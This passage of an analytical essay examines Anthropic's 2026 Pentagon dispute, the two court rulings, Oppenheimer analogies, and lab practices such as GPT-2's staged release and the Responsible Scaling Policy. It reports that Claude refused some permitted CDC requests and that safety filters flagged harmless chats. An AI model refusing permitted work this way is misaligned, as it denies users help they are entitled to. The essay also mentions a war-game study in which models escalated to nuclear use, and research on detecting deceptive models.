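Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 26 February he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon also announced a deal with OpenAI. The American-Israeli war with Iran began a day later.

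The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it could switch to other models. He also wrote that Anthropic and the department had much more in common than differences.

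The OpenAI deal roughly fits the argument from participation, because when one supplier set limits, another was ready to take the business. But it also shows a weakness in the argument, since Anthropic had been in the Pentagon's classified networks before any other frontier lab, and this gave it little power over how the military used AI once officials could turn to another supplier.

### Two laws and two courts

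The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation in March. She blocked it permanently on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

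Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model after the military had deployed it. The government later backed away from this claim, leaving only the argument that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating immediately afterwards, telling the company "we are very close here", and that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos. These talks suggest that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

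The appeals court in Washington, D.C. took the opposite view of the second designation and refused in April to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

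There was a little evidence of refusals. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the Washington court cited such episodes even though Anthropic had resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

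The law firm observes that the government needed to win only once. Contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work therefore still face legal risk, despite the California ruling. The department had not waited for the courts. Two weeks before the Washington ruling, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly complete.

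In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have decided by the start of December.

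### The Atlantic's Oppenheimer

In March The Atlantic called the dispute Amodei's Oppenheimer moment. *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), from AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, summarises the article as linking the utopian hopes once attached to nuclear energy to those now attached to AI. It presents Amodei as watching the military use his creation, reportedly in strikes on Venezuela and Iran. The Atlantic also wrote that Amodei has been known to recommend Rhodes's history and seems to compare AI researchers to the Manhattan Project's scientists.

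In this version of the comparison, the government decides how the technology is used and the builder lives with the result. That fairly describes Oppenheimer after Hiroshima, but it fits Amodei less well, because he had written limits into his contract and was fighting to keep them. Neither limit covered a raid on a foreign country in which people chose the targets. Amodei's statements also don't express the remorse people associate with Oppenheimer. He didn't say that the operations in Venezuela and Iran troubled him, and he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and was very proud of its work supporting soldiers.

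### Torenberg's Truman

Erik Torenberg of the investment firm a16z used the history of the bomb to argue for the government's side. His essay of 16 March opens with Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman as shown in the 2023 film. Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, and Truman waves a handkerchief at him, then calls him a crybaby as he leaves. Torenberg notes that Truman did call Oppenheimer a crybaby in a later letter.

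Torenberg points out that nobody in the film questions the government's right to decide. His satire, in which a private company owns the bomb and Truman is at the mercy of its executives, is meant to show how strange the alternative would be. He doesn't claim that the United States is always the most responsible steward of a new weapon, and he thinks it reasonable to wish that nobody had invented nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. But he says the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons, but only whom to entrust". In his view, "America is all we have" until those who object to military control explain why someone else deserves the power.

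A notice under the essay says the views are the author's, not a16z's. Still, a16z has an interest in the outcome because it has invested in OpenAI, which took the Pentagon's business, and in Anduril, a weapons maker that sells to the Pentagon. That interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The satire departs from the dispute in three ways. Torenberg's Truman learns of the company's conditions only when he tries to buy the bombs, whereas the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions and worked under them until it asked to change the terms. His Truman has no other supplier, but Hegseth told Amodei in person that he had many. The imaginary bomb also has a switch that disarms it over cities. The two courts came closest to disagreeing over whether Claude has anything like that switch. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a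 deployed model. The Washington majority was satisfied that the company trains restrictions into the model beforehand and could in theory change it through updates.

Anthropic's refusal was less of a veto than Torenberg implies, because the government had other suppliers and could still pursue the purposes for which Anthropic wouldn't sell Claude. Amodei made the same point, writing that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offering to help it move to another provider. His case would be weaker if Claude were the only model good enough for the work. A lab that reached a decisive lead, as some hope to, would be in much the position that Torenberg satirises.

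Torenberg's best point is that Anthropic's own rhetoric invites government control. If a company tells the public that its product may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, people will ask why a private company should have it. Others have now made this argument in court. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the judges not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. If a lab learns dread from the history of the bomb, officials who think the same history favors partnership with the state can quote the lab's warnings.

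The film scene also makes the government's role in 1945 look simpler than it was. Groves drafted the order of 25 July, which directed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August, weather permitting, and further bombs as they became ready. It left the dates to commanders in the Pacific. Truman gave no separate order for Nagasaki, and he began requiring his express permission for further atomic bombing only on 10 August, the day after that attack. The phrase "the elected government" covers a President, a general with a standing order and a legislature that was kept uninformed, and they don't have an equal claim to speak for voters.

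The same difficulty arose in 2026. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to him and the leaders he appoints. But Amodei was concerned that Congress had not yet passed laws on the surveillance AI makes possible, so a clause permitting all lawful uses would leave the matter to the executive. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an eyewitness account of the July hearing in San Francisco, mentions language in a congressional defence bill that would stop the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A person can believe that elected officials should control military AI and still think that Hegseth had no right to punish a supplier for refusing contract terms.

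### Ackerman's question about the contract

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has covered surveillance and the war on terror for decades, attacked Anthropic from the other side in his newsletter, Forever Wars. In *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, he asks what Amodei thought would happen when he signed on as a Pentagon contractor. Ackerman compares him to someone who sells a lathe to the comic-book villain Doctor Doom and is surprised when Doom builds killer robots with it, then asks whether Amodei had seen *Oppenheimer*.

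Ackerman noticed that Amodei never threatened to end the contract in his statement of 26 February. Amodei wrote that he strongly preferred to continue, and left it to the government to end the contract. In Ackerman's view, Amodei got himself fired when he could have resigned on principle, and ended up with "neither principles nor government contracts". Ackerman thinks Amodei should have worried about misuse before signing.

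On this view, a builder's real decision is whether to supply the state at all, since the state will decide everything after that. Szilard's loss of influence during the war supports this view, but it is a little unfair to Anthropic. The contract contained limits because the company had worried before signing, and for more than a year the Pentagon's conduct gave it reason to think they would hold. It misjudged how long such a large customer would accept them. After refusing, Anthropic also had remedies that nobody in the Manhattan Project had. Szilard needed the Army's permission to circulate his petition, but Amodei could publish his objections the same day and sue the department two weeks later.

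Ackerman's argument that the limits were narrow is more convincing. They protected Americans, but not foreigners, from mass surveillance, and Amodei expressly supported foreign intelligence work. The military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and Anthropic raised no objection. By this standard, the company accepted most of what a weapons contractor accepts.

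His title also implies that Oppenheimer had higher standards, but the wartime record doesn't support that. Oppenheimer sided against the colleagues who wanted to restrict the bomb's use, and he set no conditions on what the Army could do with it. If he had acted as Amodei did in February, he would have told the Secretary of War that Los Alamos would hand over bombs only for certain targets, and Groves would presumably have rejected that condition.

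Some writers were worried about actual nuclear weapons. A study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three leading models, including Claude, through simulated international crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon. Ackerman mentions the study, and Marcus's *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) rests its case that the dispute was a matter of life and death on the study and on Hegseth's demand for unrestricted use. A model playing a war game may behave differently from one advising a real commander, and the Pentagon had not proposed to let Claude launch anything. But even without an analogy to 1945, the result supports Amodei's practical claim that current models aren't reliable enough to make decisions about weapons by themselves.

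### Support from rival labs

Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, but people at other labs publicly supported it. On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, signing in their personal capacities, filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Washington case. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon two weeks earlier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2023 had told Rhodes about his readers in AI, as having joined another brief for the company.

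Supporters from outside the industry included retired military officers and 149 former judges. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that they also included the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. A coalition of labour and activist groups, including the Amazon Labor Union, had already urged Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse similar demands. Ackerman thought these workers showed the principle Amodei lacked.

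The dispute is probably the best recent test of the lesson of responsibility. Anthropic tried to shape how the military used AI, though doing so hurt the company, and it kept its own product out of the two uses it objected to. But the Pentagon didn't accept those limits as a condition of using AI, and the military replaced Claude within about seven months. Anthropic could withhold its own work, but its influence over anyone else's depended on judges, Congress and whether other labs would insist on the same limits.

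### The argument about pace

Torenberg had said that whether to build was no longer the question, but many people inside the labs thought the pace was still undecided. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace has nearly the same title, though that doesn't prove the letter changed his mind.

In its February dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic took responsibility for what a customer could do with an existing model, whereas the letter's signatories called for responsibility over work they were still doing themselves. This gives them more power in one respect, since no lab can train a frontier model without its researchers. But an engineer who slows down alone achieves nothing, because colleagues will take over the work, and a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. A letter signed across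 several companies therefore makes more sense than a private decision to work less hard. It also makes it easier for others to speak out, which may matter more than any of its demands.

Jacob Coxon went further in September, when he resigned from Anthropic with his public warning. He wrote on X, "No other human activity poses this level of danger", which Axios quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Evan Hubinger publicly backed some of Coxon's claims but stayed in his own job.

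Both men thought the danger was grave, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, perhaps because they differed about what their presence achieved. Coxon was a recent recruit whom the company could replace fairly easily, and leaving got him a public hearing that few junior researchers get. Hubinger directs research meant to detect deceptive models. If he left, that work might suffer, and someone less worried might take over. This argument from participation is more plausible for one employee than for a whole company, because a safety researcher can do useful work without making the models more capable. But almost anyone senior enough to be hard to replace can use it to justify staying. Hubinger's presence also reassures people about a company that he thinks is taking part in something with a better than one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

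Axios doesn't compare Coxon or Hubinger with the atomic scientists. It mentions nuclear weapons only in a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and says anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Torenberg could settle his thought experiment by pointing to a bomb that had already worked in a test. The employees who want a slower pace have to persuade people of a danger that the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 says today's systems can't yet cause. Meanwhile, their employers face pressure from investors to build faster.

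## Whether the reading changed what the labs did

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, a few months after Rhodes had spoken to its book club. No source connects the refusal to what the club's members might have learned from the physicists about standing up to a government, and the company was cautious long before the visit. It is also hard to tell whether reading about the bomb influenced other things the labs have done, because the people who read about it are often the same people who worry about AI.

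### Four explanations

People at the labs may have used the book to decide what to do. The best evidence would be a memo or message, written while a decision was still open, that cited the physicists as a reason for choosing one option. It would be stronger evidence if the lab had to give something up to choose that option. A recollection from years later would be weaker evidence, because people like to trace their decisions to distinguished predecessors.

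Or they may already have held a view and found encouragement for it in Rhodes. In that case the habit would be older than the reading, but they would stick to it more firmly afterwards, for instance when it began to cost money. This is hard to observe without knowing when someone read the book, and Amodei hasn't said when he read it.

Another possibility is that people who were already worried chose both the job and the book. If so, equally worried people who had never read Rhodes would take the same precautions. Jared Kaplan's account is similar, except that people became frightened on the job, as they watched the models improve, and perhaps read the book later.

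Finally, the labs may use the comparison to shape their public image. If so, it would appear more often in interviews and recruiting than in internal arguments, and the labs would use it less once it put off customers or investors.

The most direct evidence against the idea that the book guided decisions comes from *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile by Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information. They found that few people close to Anthropic could name any notable influence on Amodei outside his sister Daniela, the other co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. Their answers aren't conclusive, because people asked about influences probably think of advisers before authors, but the profile also doesn't mention the bomb at all.

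Weinberg mentioned Rhodes only in that week's newsletter for The Information, where he wrote that Amodei's fondness for the book wouldn't surprise anyone who had read the profile. He was treating Amodei's long-standing worries as the reason Amodei likes the book, not as a result of reading it.

### Two models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

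OpenAI called this an experiment and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated when to publish work that others could misuse. It didn't mention physics, although the American physicists' decision to withhold papers in 1940 is one of the best-known cases of scientists agreeing not to publish. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps the writers reasonably saw a program that could generate spam as more like a computer virus than a bomb.

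OpenAI's secrecy also differed from the physicists'. The physicists hid a measurement so that Germany would not learn that graphite worked. OpenAI announced that a larger language model worked, described roughly how it had built one, and withheld only the finished model. Later bomb builders gained a great deal from knowing that a bomb was possible, so a lab that strictly followed the physicists' example would have kept quiet about GPT-2 altogether.

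Amodei had been pushing for something closer to that. According to The Information's profile, in 2018 he began asking OpenAI to review research before publication for "information hazards", which are risks that arise merely because people know something. He worried that a paper might tip off adversaries such as China to a major advance. This is very like Szilard's worry in 1939, but the term was already familiar to people who thought about existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2011, gave as examples the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. The bomb could easily have influenced Amodei's thinking by that route, without Rhodes.

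OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a little under a quarter of the full model's 1.5 billion, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. It reasoned that many groups could already train a model as good as the 345-million version, so withholding it would achieve less. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it hoped the process would be a useful test case for developers of more powerful models.

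As of a report that summer, the company had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some of those groups also chose a staged release, so the company got more cooperation than Szilard did from Joliot. The absence of malicious use could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

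Anthropic held back a model in 2022. Roose reported that the company had built a version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but never released it publicly because employees feared people might misuse it. In March 2023 Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation. It said it had preferred to use the first Claude for safety research, and began offering the model to customers once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. That suggests the company did not want to push the frontier forward, a motive closer to the bomb's history than fear of misuse. In 2022 Haydn Belfield had used Rhodes to argue that frightened scientists can bring a dangerous technology forward by years, but there is no record of anyone at Anthropic citing Belfield or Rhodes in making the decision.

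OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark among its authors, and all three co-founded Anthropic about two years later. They seem to have brought the habit of holding models back with them, and their existing beliefs explain this more easily than anything Anthropic's staff were reading.

### Air-gapped memos and hidden badges

Amodei's personal precautions at OpenAI look more like wartime secrecy. He often wrote his offline memos in his San Francisco apartment and handed out printed copies. According to one colleague, he refused to travel to China because he feared being kidnapped. OpenAI's employees were used to seeing each other's work, but his teams kept many of their code repositories and message channels private. The profile attributes all this to people who worked with him, but it doesn't quote any of them mentioning the Manhattan Project.

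General Groves would have approved of the private channels, but the memos fit the history less well. An air-gapped computer keeps out a hacker in another country, but the Manhattan Project's worst leaks came from trusted insiders such as Klaus Fuchs, who could have carried a printed memo out of the building.

More recent events also provide reasons for such habits. In 2010 Google, where Amodei later worked, disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians after police in Vancouver arrested a Chinese executive, and held them for nearly three years. The profile doesn't date Amodei's remark about kidnapping, so he may have made it before the detentions. But someone with no interest in the history of physics could have had the same fear.

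Anthropic's offices have a similar atmosphere. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's article for The New Yorker, describes a building with no sign outside, which he first visited in May 2025. Outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. New employees learned that nearly all branded goods were banned, and a notice at the exit reminded them to hide their badges. Lewis-Kraus thought such extreme security was probably warranted, because people sometimes lurked outside with telephoto lenses.

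Los Alamos went further, since its residents got their post through a box number in Santa Fe and their driving licences had numbers instead of names. But a company with Anthropic's secrets would tell its staff to hide their badges even if nobody there had heard of Los Alamos. Investors had valued Anthropic at $350 billion by the time the article appeared, and much of that value was in files that a thief could copy.

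Anthropic's written rules depart from the clearest security lesson in the bomb's history. Its policy required stronger protection against theft as models became more capable, but it expressly excluded some attackers, including "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Fuchs was such an insider. Anthropic widened the exclusion in 2025, according to its change log. It may simply have been honest about what a private company can prevent, but anyone who took their security rules from Rhodes would probably have started with Fuchs. Leopold Aschenbrenner did use the bomb's history to argue for tighter security, but he published that argument after OpenAI had dismissed him.

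Amodei's most Szilard-like act at OpenAI concerned access to AGI, not secrecy. In 2018 he proposed a rule for the company's new for-profit arm that would require governments and companies seeking access to respect democratic and human-rights norms. Other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging whether they did. The proposal failed, and in 2026 Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms.

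Long before Anthropic had a book club, Amodei therefore believed that the builder of a powerful technology could set conditions for a government, and the speech he gave against the Iraq war at 20 suggests that the attitude is older still. If reading Rhodes affected this belief at all, it probably strengthened it. Such encouragement might help someone make an expensive decision like the refusal in 2026, but none of the reasons Amodei gave for refusing came from history.

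### A safety policy borrowed from biology

In September 2023, two months after Roose reported that Rhodes's book was popular at Anthropic, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dealt with when a lab should hold back, a question that comes up repeatedly in the bomb's history. Anthropic took its model from biology instead, loosely basing its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Those run from level 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, with stricter precautions at each level.

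Anthropic (2026) describes its own levels as "if-then" commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, then the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, but left level 4 and above mostly blank until it had a better idea of what such models would be like.

Biology suits this purpose better than the bomb does. Biologists must contain an organism while working with it, and the right precautions depend on what it can do. The Manhattan Project had safety rules for handling plutonium, but a more powerful bomb didn't require more restraint from its makers, because power was their goal.

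Biosafety levels come partly from the rules that followed the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on how to resume experiments they had paused. By 2015, Katja Grace's two studies had given people in AI safety both Asilomar and Szilard as precedents. Szilard has the more dramatic story and more admirers among AI researchers, but Anthropic's policy owes more to the biologists. Szilard's career may have been harder to turn into rules because it depended so much on his own initiative.

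The policy also provides the strongest grade of evidence, a decision that someone in a position to know has traced to a text. Anthropic says it developed classifiers, filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons, to comply with its level 3 standard. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The Information's profile adds that the filters were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. When the finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins, Amodei insisted on keeping them for safety reasons. The company has an interest in saying that its policy works, but the complaint about margins makes the claim more believable. Nobody has offered comparable evidence about Rhodes's book.

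Anthropic says the policy also led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If so, the idea of matching precautions to measured levels of danger has had more influence on how frontier labs operate than anything traceable to the Manhattan Project.

Even a written policy can be changed, though. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

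Anthropic explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Kaplan told Time that it no longer seemed sensible to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version replaced some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

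All this happened a few months after Rhodes's talk. His book contains arguments on both sides, so Kaplan could have cited Joliot and a defender of the old pledge could have cited Rotblat, but Anthropic's explanation of the change mentions neither man.

Anthropic's explanation does include a version of the lesson of state partnership. The company doubted that it could meet the most demanding security standard alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Aschenbrenner reached much the same conclusion, but Anthropic based its own on an assessment of present-day computer security and didn't need the history of the bomb.

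### People who think they are making history

The book may have affected how people at Anthropic feel about their work more than what the company decides. The phrase "once-in-a-civilization" in Weinberg's newsletter comes from a former employee. In the profile, that employee says colleagues believed in an "exponential curve that won't last forever" and saw an opportunity "to really seize this moment", which sounds more like ambition than dread. Some early employees had known of Anthropic mainly through its links with effective altruism and were surprised to find that it also employed very ambitious people who wanted to build superintelligent models.

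Former employees told The Information that Amodei encourages this sense of historic purpose and that it strengthens their loyalty. One major investor called him "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". Since he reportedly recommends Rhodes's history, the book may be one way he conveys that purpose. That is an inference, because the former employees describe his talks at company meetings and don't mention a reading list.

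Anthropic's founders also drew a sense of mission from their distrust of Sam Altman. Someone who talked to them often in the early days remembered adults saying, "This guy will bring the end of the world," and called it "an incredibly productive rallying cry". People who already believe that a particular man must not build a technology first don't need a history book to make their work seem urgent. The physicists of 1942 also had a rival to keep them at work, but theirs was Hitler, who was far worse, and they had much better grounds for fearing what he would do.

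Amodei's alarm also seems to have started with the models. He said on a podcast in 2023 that he had "freaked out" about what GPT-2 was leading to, while some colleagues thought it primitive, and that he hadn't known if he was "crazy or prescient". In 2019, according to a former OpenAI leader, the safety team delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months because it feared that GPT-3 could be AGI. GPT-3 had not been trained yet, and it turned out not to be AGI. Like the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, the team tried to rule out a disaster before running the test. But it was extrapolating from GPT-2, which is enough to explain the worry.

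Critics call this sort of talk marketing, and Anthropic did open a television commercial during the 2026 World Cup with dark images, including a row of tombstones. But speaking this way has had drawbacks for the speakers. Some money managers wish Amodei would "stop scaring everyone", and Jacob Coxon resigned to give his warning before any of his shares had vested. The Information also reports that Amodei turned down a director's suggestion of a campaign about AI's benefits because "the stakes here are more existential".

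The comparison with the bomb has been poor publicity, as Torenberg's essay showed, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have advertised its interest in Rhodes. The readers' interest is therefore unlikely to be mainly for show, though an executive may still choose his comparisons carefully in an interview.

Nate Soares, an AI researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has known Amodei for more than a decade, describes Amodei's character more bluntly. He told The Information that it takes "a certain kind of person" to engage with the arguments about AI's dangers "but still start the AI company". Such a person would probably be drawn to Szilard, who feared the bomb but still lobbied the government to pursue it.
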